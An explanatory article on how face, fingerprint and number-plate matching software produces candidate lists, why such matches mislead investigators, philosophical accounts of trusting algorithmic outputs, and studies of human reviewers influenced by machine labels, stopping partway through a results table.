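# Epistemic Risk from Algorithmic Identification: How Machine Matches Shape What Investigators Believe

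## How a machine match is made and passed on

Algorithmic identification is the use of software to propose who someone is by comparing a trace of that person, such as a face on a security camera or a fingerprint on a window, with records of people whose names are on file. Police forces use it to search for suspects, border agencies use it to check travellers, and some shops and casinos use it to watch for people they have barred. Number-plate readers identify vehicles in a similar way. Usually one person looks at the software's output and another acts on it, so by the time officers make an arrest, several people may share a belief that began with a computer's ranking of photographs.

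Epistemic risk is the risk of ending up with a false or unjustified belief. A detective who names the right man for a bad reason has a true but unjustified belief, and may name the wrong man next time by reasoning the same way. How much risk a match brings depends on what the software does and on what each person who handles its output can see.

### One record or a whole gallery

Face recognition software does two jobs. Verification compares a new picture with a single record to check that people are who they claim to be, as when a phone unlocks for its owner or an airport gate compares a traveller with a passport photograph. Identification compares a picture of an unknown person with every record in a database to find out who it might be. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, calls verification one-to-one matching and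 identification one-to-many matching.

Investigators mostly need identification, which compares a picture of an unknown person (the probe image) with a database of known people (the gallery). The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* lists arrest photographs, driving licence photographs and images from the internet among the possible galleries.

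A traveller at a passport gate claims an identity and is there to object if the gate stays shut. An identification search involves no such claim, and the person whose record comes up is usually somewhere else and doesn't know about the search. The person in the probe image may not be in the gallery at all.

Searching a larger gallery also produces more false matches. A false match is a reported match between two different people, and the false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that produce one at a given setting. At a rate of one in 100,000, an impostor at a passport gate, who is compared with one person, has a one in 100,000 chance of being matched. Searching a gallery of a million strangers at the same setting yields about ten false matches per probe image on average. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detection of false positives by human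 reviewers* that identification therefore needs a stricter setting than verification for the same level of security.

### From probe image to candidate list

A search begins with human choices. Clare Garvie, who studies police face recognition and advises defence lawyers on it, described them in a sworn statement in June 2021. An officer with camera footage picks one frame out of many. The officer may also choose which gallery to search, and someone may edit the picture first. Analysts have pasted in open eyes or a chin from another person's photograph, or mirrored the visible half of a face to fill in the hidden half. The software cannot distinguish the added pixels from the original ones and gives both the same weight.

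The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) describes the three automatic stages in detail. First, a detector finds the face and shrinks it to a square, typically between 112 and 256 pixels across, which is too small to show skin pores and similar detail. A neural network trained on large numbers of labelled faces then converts the square into a template, a list of numbers that should be much the same for any two pictures of one person and different for pictures of two people. Finally, a comparator computes how close two templates are, for instance by treating each as an arrow in a space of many dimensions and measuring the angle between them.

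The software produces a similarity score, which measures how alike two templates are, not the probability that they come from the same person. Developers choose their own scales. The National Academies mention some from 0 to 1, some from 0 to 100 and one that goes up to 19,000, so a score of 95 can't be interpreted without knowing which product produced it. A low score is also ambiguous, because it can result from comparing two different people or from a bad photograph of the same person.

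In most searches, the program compares the probe's template with every template in the gallery and sorts the results by similarity score. Some systems then report a match only if its score is above a set threshold. A casino that watches its door for barred gamblers needs a high threshold, because most visitors are not in the gallery and should not trigger an alert. Criminal investigators usually search without a threshold. Their systems return a candidate list, a ranked set of the gallery entries most similar to the probe, and the agency chooses its length. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025), a test for the British interior ministry, assumed up to 200 candidates for a search after the event, and up to six when an officer photographs someone with a phone and searches on the spot.

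Leaving out the threshold is reasonable because blur or poor light can lower the true person's score into the range of strangers' scores, and a high threshold would then exclude the record investigators want. But without a threshold, the software returns a full list whether or not the person is in the gallery. According to the National Academies, such a system has a false positive identification rate of 100 percent, because every search for an absent person returns candidates. All of those candidates are wrong, but the list looks just like one that includes the right person.

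### Fingerprints and number plates

Automated fingerprint search follows the same plan. The *Fingerprint Sourcebook* of the US Office of Justice Programs reports that the designers of the first systems wanted software that would reduce each print to a template and search a database for a short list of probable candidates. The National Academies' *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* separates ten-print searches, which usually start from clean impressions that staff took at an arrest or for a background check, from latent print searches, which start from marks left at a crime scene. Latent print searches are much harder because the mark often comes from only part of a finger.

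Latent print searches also rely more on human skill than face searches do. NIST, the US standards institute, describes a routine in which an expert examiner decides which marks from the scene are worth searching, traditionally marks up their ridge features for the software to work from, and then compares the listed candidates by hand. The search result therefore depends partly on how the examiner read the print. Indovina (2009) shows such a result as a table of twenty rows, each with a rank, a record number and a score. Face searches need no such markup, and Edakoth and colleagues note that many of the staff who review face matches have no formal training in comparing faces.

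Number-plate readers have less in common with either. *Automated License Plate Recognition*, from the International Association of Chiefs of Police, explains that a camera photographs the plate and character-recognition software turns the picture into letters and digits. A program then compares these with a hot list, a database of plates that interest the police, and sends an alert if it finds a match. The officer assesses a single plate reading rather than choosing from a ranked list of faces.

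A plate reader can produce an error in two ways. The software may misread a character, or it may read the plate correctly and match it to an outdated entry on a list. CBS News traced plate-reader mistakes to both machine and administrative error. An officer can catch a misreading by looking at the plate, but can't tell from the plate that the owner recovered the stolen car last month. Police Magazine says that a hit does not amount to probable cause for a stop and that operators should confirm the warrant behind it. Probable cause is the level of suspicion US law requires before an arrest. Even a correct hit identifies only the vehicle, not the driver.

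### What each person in the chain receives

Suppose a man steals a watch from a shop, and a camera above the door records his face from a steep angle in bad light. The police compare one frame with two million arrest photographs and set no minimum similarity score. No force has ever arrested the thief, so his picture isn't among them. The software returns fifty candidates. The first scores 0.71, the second 0.70, and the fourth, a man named Cole with an old conviction for shoplifting, 0.69.

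The reviewer compares the probe image with the candidates the machine returned and accepts or rejects the result. The reviewer has the full ranked list and, on some systems, the scores and arrest histories, which is more than anyone later in the chain will see. But if a colleague edited the frame, the reviewer may not have the original, and nothing on the screen shows whether the thief is in the gallery. Garvie warns that arrest histories may lead an analyst to prefer a candidate whose record fits the crime over one whose face fits better, which is a danger for Cole.

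Longer lists make a reviewer more likely to accept a stranger, and the National Academies calculate by how much. A reviewer who wrongly accepts one stranger in a hundred, and who looks at fifty strangers, will accept at least one of them with a probability of 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 percent. The calculation treats the fifty judgements as independent and equally difficult, which real ones aren't, because the software picked all fifty for their likeness to the same face. In Britain, according to the National Physical Laboratory, more than one officer typically reviews the list, but in Cole's case a single reviewer accepts the match.

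The investigator is the person who acts on an accepted match, in this case a detective. The same officer may both accept the match and act on it. Otherwise, the detective gets a short message with Cole's name, his arrest photograph, the words "possible match" and a warning that this is a lead only. The message leaves out the other forty-nine candidates, Cole's fourth place and the closeness of the scores. The detective can't tell from the sharp arrest photograph that the frame was poor, and will learn this only by asking to see the frame.

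Some of the information removed before a match reaches the detective is useful. *Next Generation Identification system*, a report on the FBI's tests of its own fingerprint search, found that the gap between the first and second scores was the best indicator that the first candidate was the right one. A detective who receives only one name cannot see that gap. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) uses another clue. When the top candidate has several pictures in the gallery, the ranks of that candidate's other pictures help to show whether the person in the probe is in the gallery at all. A score that does reach the detective may do harm. Garvie describes scores displayed as percentages, and a reader can easily mistake "99%" for the chance that the man is guilty.

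The warning on the message is standard in the United States. Garvie (2023) writes in *What Defense Counsel Should Know About Facial Recognition Technology* that most agencies there treat a match as a lead and say that it isn't probable cause. She wrote in an earlier statement that most of them do not define how much further investigation is enough. The detective needs independent corroboration, meaning evidence for the identification that the match did not produce or strengthen. Cole's telephone at the scene or the watch in his flat would count.

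The detective goes to the witness instead, a shop assistant who saw the thief for a few seconds, and shows her six photographs, including Cole's. She knows nothing about the search, as is proper, because the details could sway her. Police do not always withhold such details from witnesses. Garvie lists practices that reveal whom the police suspect: showing the suspect's photograph alone, saying that it came from face recognition, or printing the score beside it. Even without such hints, Cole's photograph is in front of her because a computer found that he looks like the thief, and she picks him.

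A judge now reads in a warrant application that an eyewitness identified Cole from a set of photographs. Garvie found that such applications often don't mention the search, or refer to it only by the name of a company or a database. A judge who doesn't know of the search has no reason to ask about candidates one to three.

The prosecutor receives the file last. In the United States, prosecutors must hand over material that tends to clear the accused. Garvie argues that this includes the rest of the candidate list, because it points to other people who might have committed the crime. But prosecutors can only hand over records that still exist, and few agencies have rules for keeping search records. By this point, four people have in some way supported the identification of Cole. Only one of them saw the thief, and she was shown Cole's photograph only because of the candidate list.

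### Two biases and three failures

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to stop checking because of it, when other evidence points elsewhere. The reviewer shows it if he notices that Cole's ears are the wrong shape but accepts him as the match anyway because the software ranked him high. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, and to interpret evidence as supporting it. It can occur with or without a machine. A detective who is sure Cole is the culprit looks for footage of him near the shop and never asks whether he was at work that afternoon. Evidence that he was at work would be a defeater, which is information that should lower or remove confidence in a belief.

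Writers do not always distinguish deference to the algorithm from confirmation bias. Garvie treats a reviewer's deference as a form of confirmation bias, and in practice one may well strengthen the other. The distinction is still useful, because a detective with no particular trust in computers can keep believing that Cole is the suspect.

"Misidentification" can likewise mean any of three failures: the machine puts forward someone other than the person in the probe, a person accepts that error, or the accepted error shapes other evidence, such as the choice of a photograph to show a witness. In Cole's case, the machine was bound to err because somebody searched without a threshold for a man who wasn't in the gallery. The reviewer could still have rejected all fifty candidates or judged the frame too poor to compare, and Cole would never have been involved. An accuracy test of the software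 alone measures only the machine's errors, not what the reviewer and the detective did with them.

A match can shape other evidence even when it is correct. If Cole had been the thief, the shop assistant would still have seen his photograph because of the candidate list. A detective who counted her choice as independent corroboration would have been right that Cole was the thief, but would have had weaker grounds for believing it than he thought.

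## What a match gives a person reason to believe

A match makes it more likely that a particular person is the one in the probe image. How much more likely depends on the size of the gallery, the strictness of the threshold and the chance that the person in the probe image was in the gallery. A detective who receives only a name and a photograph knows none of these.

### How often a returned face is the culprit's

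Suppose, using invented numbers, that the police search a gallery of a million people with software that has a false match rate of one in 100,000. Suppose also that there is an even chance the culprit is in the gallery, and that if he is, the software returns him 90 percent of the time. On average, such a search returns ten innocent people (1,000,000 ÷ 100,000) and 0.45 culprits (0.5 × 0.9), so about 4 percent of the returned faces belong to culprits (0.45 ÷ 10.45).

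A stricter threshold changes the answer a great deal, and so does the guess about the gallery:

| False match rate | Innocent people per search | Culprit's share of returned faces | The same share if the chance that he is in the gallery is one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 4% | 1% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 31% | 8% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 82% | 47% |

The last column matters because investigators rarely know whether the culprit is in the gallery. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* calls this uncertainty a central problem of one-to-many identification. According to the National Academies, no algorithm can yet recognize when a person is absent without becoming worse at finding people who are present.

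The calculation makes several simplifications. It holds the 90 percent fixed, although a stricter threshold also misses more culprits, especially in poor frames. It gives everyone in the gallery the same chance of resembling the culprit and the same chance of having committed the crime. It leaves out how far above the threshold each face scored. It also assumes that the person in the frame committed the crime, although a search can identify that person correctly and still lead to a false belief about who did it.

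The shares are also averages over many searches, and the chance for a single result can differ. Suppose a search at one in a million returns exactly one face. Either the search found the culprit and no strangers, or it missed him and found one stranger. When strangers turn up at random at an average of one per search, finding none is as likely as finding one, so the odds that the face is the culprit's are 0.45 to 0.55. That is a 45 percent chance, compared with the average share of 31 percent.

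Even the weakest match in the table is powerful evidence. Before the search, each person in the gallery had a one in two million chance of being the culprit. A match at the loosest setting raises that to about one in 23, an increase of more than 80,000 times, but the person is still probably innocent. Investigators who know that only one stranger in 100,000 would match can wrongly conclude that the chance that the matched person is a stranger is also one in 100,000. That would be true only if the police had started with an even chance that the person was the culprit.

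Tests on small sets of faces made the problem easy to overlook. *The MegaFace Benchmark* (2015), an early test with a million extra faces, noted that researchers usually reported results on the then-standard test at false match rates of 1 to 5 percent. At 1 percent, a search of a million people would return 10,000 strangers.

Cole's search had no threshold, so these shares don't apply to it. It returned fifty candidates, at most one of whom could have been the thief, so the average candidate had a 2 percent chance or less of being him. The first candidate on such a list is more likely to be the right person than the fiftieth. But even software that never ranked a stranger above the right person would put the culprit first only when he was in the gallery, which in the invented example is half the time.

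### Why "93% match" is not a 93% chance

A similarity score of 93 is not a percentage, even if its scale ends at 100. Some scores do not look like percentages. In 2025, Grother, who works on face recognition tests at NIST, showed a sample candidate list with scores from 3.142 down to 0.016. Even products that use the same scale can distribute their scores differently. According to the National Academies, some developers let scores form a rough bell curve, while others push nearly all same-person pairs to 100 and nearly all different-person pairs to 0.

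To turn a score into the probability that two pictures show the same person, an investigator needs to know how likely that was before anyone saw the score. The investigator also needs to know how many times as often the score occurs for two pictures of the same person as for pictures of two different people, in images of similar quality. Multiplying the odds before the score by this ratio gives the odds after it.

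Suppose a score of 93 is 10,000 times as common among same-person pairs as among different-person pairs. At a passport gate where 99 in 100 travellers carry their own passport, the odds that a traveller is the passport's owner start at 99 to 1, and a score of 93 raises them to 990,000 to 1. In the search of a million people, each person starts with about a one in two million chance of being the person sought, and the same score raises that to about one in 200. An officer who learned to interpret a 93 at the border would greatly overestimate how likely a match with that score is to be correct in a detective's search.

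Some scores can't show whether a match is correct, whatever the scale. In its 2019 tests, NIST found that for at least 5 percent of images, the software often ranked the right person first but with a score so weak that true and false matches were indistinguishable, so a person had to judge the match.

### Why larger galleries hold closer lookalikes

A larger gallery produces more false matches, and the stranger most similar to the person being searched for is also a closer likeness. The National Academies compare this to height, since the tallest of 10,000 people will usually be taller than the tallest of 1,000, though not by much.

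An error rate per comparison doesn't show how much reason a search match gives a person to believe it is correct. *Biometric Performance as a Function of Gallery Size* (2019) found that one such rate barely moved as a gallery grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, even though the software needed more and more measurements of each face to keep putting the right person first equally often. A search reports the highest score among many comparisons, so the best wrong candidate scores higher than a typical pair of strangers does in a one-to-one test, as *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* (2023) explains.

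In *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026) searched galleries of 500, 5,000 and about 24,000 arrest photographs for the closest match who was the wrong person. The people they found in larger galleries looked systematically more like the probe than ordinary fillers, the known innocent people whose photographs complete a line-up. The study used only eight men as culprits, and the largest gallery came from a later release of the photograph collection, so gallery size may not explain the whole difference. But the result agrees with earlier work, and NIST also reports that larger galleries tend to produce higher scores because they contain more people who look similar.

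A search's accuracy depends on how many people in the gallery belong to the same demographic group as the person in the probe. According to Argueta and colleagues, doubling the number of men in the gallery makes searches for men less accurate but hardly affects searches for women. A gallery of arrest photographs in which one group is heavily represented will therefore contain closer lookalikes for members of that group.

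The height comparison doesn't hold for relatives. When testers placed a photograph of one adult sister among 12 million strangers and searched with a photograph of the other, every algorithm they tried returned the sister as the most similar face. The National Academies add that a similarity threshold could have excluded her but would not reliably exclude an identical twin. About 0.4 percent of US births are identical twins.

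A close resemblance in a search result is therefore weaker evidence than it feels. If an officer happens to pass a man in the street who looks just like the thief, the resemblance is surprising. But when a computer has searched two million faces for the ones most like the thief's, the officer should expect a close resemblance whether or not the thief's own face was among those searched.

### A thermometer or a witness

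People can learn the temperature from a thermometer without knowing how it works. If they learn it from a colleague who has just come in from outside, they depend on her competence and honesty. *Computational Beliefs* (Grindrod, 2019) asks which of these cases a belief based on a machine-learning algorithm resembles. Its main examples are everyday ones, such as believing that a road is jammed because a map app shows a traffic warning.

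By ruling out the alternatives, Grindrod concludes that the belief is what the philosopher Ernest Sosa calls instrumental belief, the kind people form with a thermometer or a compass. It isn't simply perception, because seeing the warning justifies only the belief that the app is displaying it. It isn't the user's own inference, because the algorithm worked it out from the data. And it isn't testimony, because an app has no beliefs and no intention to communicate.

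On this account, the user of an instrument needs a positive reason to think it reliable. Grindrod imagines an app of unknown origin that appears on an academic's phone and reports whether people enjoyed his articles. The academic would have no reason to believe the app until he learned something about its record or its maker. Some philosophers think people may believe a speaker unless there is a reason for doubt, but Grindrod argues that this default does not extend to apps.

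A driver can get a positive reason from experience, because the road soon comes into view. Experience is a poorer guide for a detective, who is still trying to find out whether Cole stole the watch. If a court convicts Cole partly because of the search, the detective will count the search as a success whether or not Cole did it. The detective's reason has to come from tests of similar searches, run by people who know the right answers.

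Searches without a threshold differ from a thermometer in another way. A thermometer gives a temperature, which is either right or wrong, and a casino alert likewise indicates that a visitor is on the barred list. Cole's search indicated only that fifty records resembled the frame more closely than the rest did. That was true, and it would have been true even if none of the fifty records belonged to the man in the frame. It was the reviewer who claimed that Cole was that man. SWGDE, a US working group that publishes guidance on digital evidence, holds that neither a returned candidate nor a trained person's comparison of two faces is a positive identification.

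For the detective, the match is testimony, because the detective never sees the ranking and relies on the reviewer's word that two faces match. A single match can therefore involve both kinds of belief, since the reviewer relies on an instrument and the detective relies on the reviewer. This is a problem if the reviewer accepted Cole mainly because the software ranked him high. The detective then credits the reviewer with a judgement that the reviewer didn't really make.

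### Who answers for an output nobody can explain

When a colleague gives wrong information about the traffic, the person who relied on her can ask why and can blame her if she was careless. When a map app is wrong, there is nobody to question or blame in this way. Grindrod calls this an epistemic responsibility gap, adapting an argument by Andreas Matthias about moral responsibility. Grindrod illustrates Matthias's argument with two police forces. In one, an officer decides whether to release a suspect on bail, and he has to justify his decision if the suspect reoffends. In the other, a learning algorithm makes the decision. The senior officer who adopted the algorithm can answer for adopting it but not for that particular output.

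When the users of an ordinary instrument can't explain how it works, somebody else can. But a neural network may contain millions of adjustable weights, and even its developers cannot say how these produced one output rather than another. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, finds the same difficulty in laboratories. Scientists cannot check everything their colleagues do, so they have to trust one another, and in this sense they can trust only someone who can take responsibility. They may rely on an instrument they don't understand if an accountable person does understand it, but with opaque AI there is no such person.

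Koskinen considers whether a human and a machine could form a single unit for which the human answers, and concludes that this doesn't fit well with how scientists keep trust under control. Koskinen writes only about science, but police come close to this arrangement when they require a reviewer. The reviewer can answer for his own comparison of Cole's face with the frame, but not for why the software ranked Cole fourth and another man fifth.

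How much opacity matters is debatable. Developers who cannot explain a particular output may still be able to measure how often the outputs are right. If a good record of accuracy is enough to justify belief, opacity is a smaller problem.

### Whether a good record is enough

Durán, in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, argues that belief in an algorithm's output can be justified on reliabilist grounds. Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer can explain the process. For Durán, that process includes the code, technical tests, the scientific ideas that developers built into the algorithm, and scrutiny by people outside the project.

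The philosopher Paul Humphreys objected that a few errors can be grave enough to undermine a good record even though they hardly change the statistics. Durán illustrates the objection with a face recognition algorithm that has repeatedly identified suspects correctly but then places an innocent person at a crime scene. On Humphreys's view, people should stop regarding the algorithm as reliable. Durán agrees that such errors are a real challenge but considers this response too drastic, since every algorithm will eventually make such an error.

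Durán offers several conditions under which people may keep their confidence. One is that they run the algorithm again, because a random glitch is unlikely to recur. This test catches very few errors in a face search, because the same frame and gallery will normally produce the same lookalike. A repeated result shows that any error isn't a random glitch, but not whether the man is the thief.

A more useful condition is that the system is used in the context it was designed for. If developers designed it for uncovered faces, its record is weak evidence of how well it identifies people in surgical masks. Durán recommends suspending judgement about such cases until the original conditions return or someone adapts the system, but still using it for the cases it handles well. The same reasoning applies to dark or steeply angled frames.

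People must also give up their reasons for calling an algorithm reliable when better reasons show the old ones were mistaken. Durán's example is a pair of papers from 2016 and 2017 that reported about 95 percent accuracy in telling criminals from non-criminals by their faces. The figure came almost entirely from matching facial traits between two sets of photographs, with no supporting theory of why people commit crimes. Durán adds that people should check critical outputs against other information. In one case, an American system wrongly flagged a patient as a drug shopper because her pets' prescriptions were listed under her name.

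These conditions are sensible, but the defence works only if somebody knows the algorithm's track record. In Durán's forensic example, the algorithm has a flawless history of identifying the right suspects. People can establish such a history only if they have another way to find out who the right suspects were. Durán notes that forensic experts can often use DNA for this, and that it is harder when no DNA is available.

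It also matters what an accuracy record measures. The best algorithms of 2023 returned the right entry in 99.9 percent of searches of 12 million arrest photographs, according to the National Academies. That figure is for searches using good photographs of people who were in the gallery. Software that performed equally well in the invented search, at one in 100,000, would still return mostly strangers. Its matches would therefore be an unreliable basis for believing that a returned face is the culprit's, even though the software would be reliable at finding people.

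Whoever sets the match threshold affects which kind of reliability a system has. Kotsoglou and Oswald (2020), in *The long arm of the algorithm?*, point out that manufacturers choose a default threshold and users can change it, so the result already depends on a view about how many false matches are acceptable. English law requires an objective basis for the suspicion that justifies a stop and search. Kotsoglou and Oswald doubt that officers are entitled to treat the result as objective when others have chosen the threshold for them.

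### Statistical evidence and the cold hit

Kotsoglou and Oswald also object that the output is general, because a false match rate describes a great many comparisons and an arrest concerns one man. Philosophers have long argued about whether such evidence can justify a belief about an individual, usually starting with simpler cases. In one, a thousand people attend a concert, but only ten have paid and the rest climbed the fence. There is a 99 percent chance that a randomly chosen member of the audience climbed the fence, but few people think a court should hold him liable on that basis. Many would accept the word of a witness who saw him climb, even if such witnesses are right only nine times in ten. If only probability mattered, the statistic would be the better evidence.

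A cold hit is a match to someone when nothing else connects them to the crime. It depends on rates, like the concert statistic, but also on what one particular person looks like, as the witness's testimony does.

Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that the witness's evidence has a causal connection with what the man did, which the statistic lacks. A correct cold hit does well on this test. If Cole had stolen the watch, his face would have produced both the frame and the arrest photograph, and that would explain why they look alike. In a false hit, two men happen to resemble each other. The detective receives the same message either way, so he can't use Thomson's test to distinguish a correct hit from a false one. But the test does show that he still needs to rule out coincidence.

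David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed sensitivity instead. Evidence is sensitive if it would have been different had the accused not done the deed. The concert statistic is not sensitive, because it would be the same if this man had paid. Grindrod applies the idea to instruments and asks whether the instrument would have given a false positive in the closest situation where the belief is false.

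Suppose Cole did steal the watch, and the police found him with a face search set to a false match rate of one in 100,000. Had somebody else stolen it, the camera would have recorded a different face, and the search would almost certainly not have returned Cole. The match is therefore sensitive evidence of his guilt, unless the most likely other thief is his brother, who may look like him. But the belief that the search has found the thief, whoever he is, is not sensitive if the search has no threshold, because it would have returned a full list even if the thief were not on it. If Cole is innocent, the match fails the sensitivity test, because the search returned him even though he didn't steal the watch. The detective would have to know whether Cole did it before he could apply the test.

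Enoch, Spectre and Fisher value sensitivity partly because of incentives. If courts convicted people on statistics that don't depend on what the accused did, people would have less reason to obey the law. The prospect of a cold hit gives a would-be thief some reason to stay out of the shop, but someone who merely looks like the thief can do nothing to avoid being matched.

Martin Smith's answer is normic support. Evidence gives a conclusion this kind of support if it would take an explanation for the conclusion to be false despite the evidence. If the witness at the concert was wrong, there must be an explanation, such as bad light or a lie. If the randomly chosen man turns out to have paid, nothing needs explaining, because somebody had to be among the ten who paid. A false match in the first row of the table needs no special explanation either, because every search produces about ten. Even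 at one in ten million, the explanation may be only that two people look alike. Smith's test is the hardest of these for a cold hit to pass, and it may be too hard, because someone who applies it consistently might also have to reject a cold hit from DNA, where coincidence can be far less likely.

In *Relevance and Risk*, Gardiner measures evidence by the possible errors it rules out. An experienced birdwatcher knows that the bird she sees is a red-shouldered hawk because the bands on its tail rule out similar local species. A beginner who has never learned to count the bands doesn't know this, even if she guesses right. Neither has to rule out a lifelike robot, because that possibility is too remote unless there is a robot convention nearby.

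On this view, Cole's match leaves open the most obvious possibility, that he is a stranger who looks like the thief. The search can't exclude such people because it selects for resemblance. The possibility that the thief has never been arrested is just as ordinary. For most suspects, a twin is a remote possibility, and the detective can ignore it until he hears that Cole has one.

Gardiner also argues that more distant possibilities become relevant as the consequences of a mistake become more serious. In an example adapted from Keith DeRose, two people put off a visit to the bank because they remember that it opened on a Saturday six months ago. That memory is a good enough reason for the one who has two weeks to deposit her pay cheque, but not for the one who may be evicted if the bank is shut. Likewise, a cold hit may justify checking where Cole was that afternoon but fall far short of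 justifying his arrest.

Gardiner's account is the most useful to an investigator because it indicates what to look for next. But the investigator also needs the arithmetic, because whether a lookalike is an ordinary possibility or a remote one depends on the size of the gallery and the match threshold.

The dispute also has limited effect on police work. When the probability that the returned person is the culprit is 4 or 31 percent, people who think only probability matters and people who reject that view agree that nobody should believe he is the culprit. They disagree only about very strict searches in which the culprit was probably in the gallery. In those cases, the first group would say that a high enough probability justifies the belief, and the second would still require evidence about this man in particular.

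### Whether a person should defer to a better instrument

There is a serious argument for following the machine. Suppose software and a reviewer both judge whether pairs of pictures show the same person. The software is right 95 times in 100 and the reviewer 80 times, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on 23 pairs in 100, and the software will be right on 19 of those and the reviewer on 4. A reviewer who always overrides the software therefore corrects 4 of its errors and adds 19 of his own. However confident he feels, he does better by never overriding it unless he can tell the 4 pairs from the 19.

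The real figures for search are more lopsided than these. No person could look through 12 million arrest photographs and find the right one 999 times in 1,000. The National Academies describe a photograph so blurred that most algorithms failed to find its match among 12 million people, yet one algorithm ranked the right person sixteenth and another forty-second. People already trust a thermometer over their own sense of how warm a room is, and few would criticize them for it.

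The argument assumes that the software is 95 percent accurate on the pictures in question. If its accuracy falls to 70 percent on dark, steeply angled frames and the reviewer's stays at 80, they will disagree on 38 pairs in 100 and the reviewer will be right on 24 of them, so deferring to the software will add more errors than it removes. Reviewers also do worse on poor frames, so the software may still be more accurate than they are, but a figure from good photographs cannot establish that.

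Later tests with images of one of the 2013 Boston Marathon bombers show how much a search result depends on the image used. Testers put a photograph of him into a gallery of 12 million people. When they searched with one surveillance image, ten recent algorithms ranked him first, despite blur and a partly hidden chin. When they used another image, taken from above and in shadow, none of the 2023 algorithms found him. Tech Policy Press' *Why We Shouldn't Trust Facial Recognition's Glowing Test Scores* argues more broadly that benchmark pictures leave out much of what happens on a street. It reports that webcam pictures from service desks make up 14 percent of NIST's test images, and argues that even these are too tidy. The article is a commentary with no measurements of its own, but its argument is consistent with the Boston result.

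The argument for deference also depends on the person and the software judging the same evidence, which they often don't. Face recognition software usually shrinks the image of a face until moles and scars disappear. A reviewer with a sharp original may see a mole that only one of the two men has, and the National Academies say that such a feature can be enough to exclude a candidate. Rejecting a match for that reason is very different from rejecting it because the face somehow looks wrong. Learning that a colleague pasted new eyes into the frame is also a different kind of reason. It doesn't show that Cole is innocent, but it removes much of the reason to think him guilty.

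The software does not take alibis into account. Suppose a search at a false match rate of one in a million returns a man, and the odds that he is the culprit are 0.45 to 1, a probability of 31 percent. A record then shows that he clocked in at work that afternoon. Colleagues sometimes clock in for each other, so suppose that such a record is ten times as likely if he is innocent as if he is guilty. The odds fall to 0.045 to 1, a probability of about 4 percent. At the strictest setting in the table, the same record lowers the probability from 82 percent to 31 percent.

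The 82 percent already fully accounts for the software's accuracy, so a detective who dismisses the alibi record because the computer is usually right counts that accuracy twice.

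## Experiments in which people see the machine's answer

A reviewer who overrides good software makes the results worse unless he can tell its errors from its correct answers. To test whether people can do this, psychologists have shown them two faces along with a machine's answer and asked whether the faces belong to the same person. The task is closer to a passport officer's than to a police reviewer's, because participants judge one pair at a time and never see a candidate list.

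### Two ways a label can change an answer

Signal detection theory is a method for analysing decisions that people make from uncertain impressions. It assumes that each pair of faces gives the viewer some impression of likeness, and that the viewer says "same" when the impression is stronger than a private cut-off. Sensitivity is how well the viewer's impressions distinguish pairs showing the same person from pairs showing different people. It is unrelated to the sensitivity of evidence that Enoch, Spectre and Fisher proposed. The criterion is the cut-off, and a viewer with a lower criterion is readier to say "same".

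Suppose a woman judges 100 pairs that show one person and 100 that show two. Without labels, she says "same" to 80 of the same-person pairs and 20 of the different-person pairs. Then the word "same" appears beside every pair. She might become readier to agree, or she might stop looking carefully at the faces:

| | "Same" to 100 same-person pairs | "Same" to 100 different-person pairs | Correct answers out of 200 | Sensitivity | Criterion |
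|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 80 | 20 | 160 | 1.68 | 0 |
| Readier to say "same" | 90 | 34 | 156 | 1.69 | −0.43 |
| Less able to see a difference | 70 | 30 | 140 | 1.05 | 0 |

The last two columns are calculated from H, the rate at which she says "same" for same-person pairs, and F, the rate at which she says it for different-person pairs. The function z converts a rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.2) is −0.84. Sensitivity is z(H) − z(F), and the criterion is −½ × [z(H) + z(F)].

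In the second row, her accuracy hardly changes, because she gains 10 correct answers on same-person pairs and loses 14 on different-person pairs. But she now accepts 34 strangers instead of 20. An experiment that reported only average accuracy would miss most of this change.

### What a wrong label does

Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, imitated the screen that staff watch at automatic passport gates. They ran three experiments, each with thirty students who compared 210 pairs of photographs. In 195 of the pairs, both photographs showed the same person. In the first two experiments, a coloured label beside the pair was right 60 percent of the time and wrong 20 percent of the time. The rest of the time it read "unresolved", which left the students to decide alone. The researchers assigned the labels themselves, without software. They told students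 in the first experiment to ignore the labels, and students in the second to check each pair carefully because some labels were wrong.

For *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020), Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin gave 376 paid volunteers in Maryland a paper test with twelve pairs of faces. They excluded 33 who misjudged pairs of celebrities. Some volunteers saw each pair labelled "same person" or "different people", and read that either a computer or another person had made that decision. Another group saw no labels. Each pair carried one label for half of the volunteers who saw labels and the opposite label for the other half, so the labels were wrong half the time.

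In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions on human*, Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) repeated the test with 150 people, again with labels that were wrong half the time. For one group, a digital mask covered the lower part of one face in each pair.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers when people saw a correct label, no label or a wrong label. The figures for the two Maryland studies count "not sure" as "different", and their unlabelled figures come from separate groups of people.

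| Experiment | Same-person pairs: right / none / wrong | Different-person pairs: right / none / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fysh and Bindemann, told to ignore labels | 81 / 76 / 72 | 69 / 63 / 61 |
| Fysh and Bindemann, told to check each pair | 85 / 74 / 66 | 70 / 69 / 48 |
| Howard and colleagues | 72 / 70 / 66 | 83 / 81 / 75 |
| Barragan and colleagues, no masks | 82 / 69 / 75 | 84 / 86 / 79 |
| Barragan and colleagues, one face masked | 59 / – / 52 | 87 / – / 67 |

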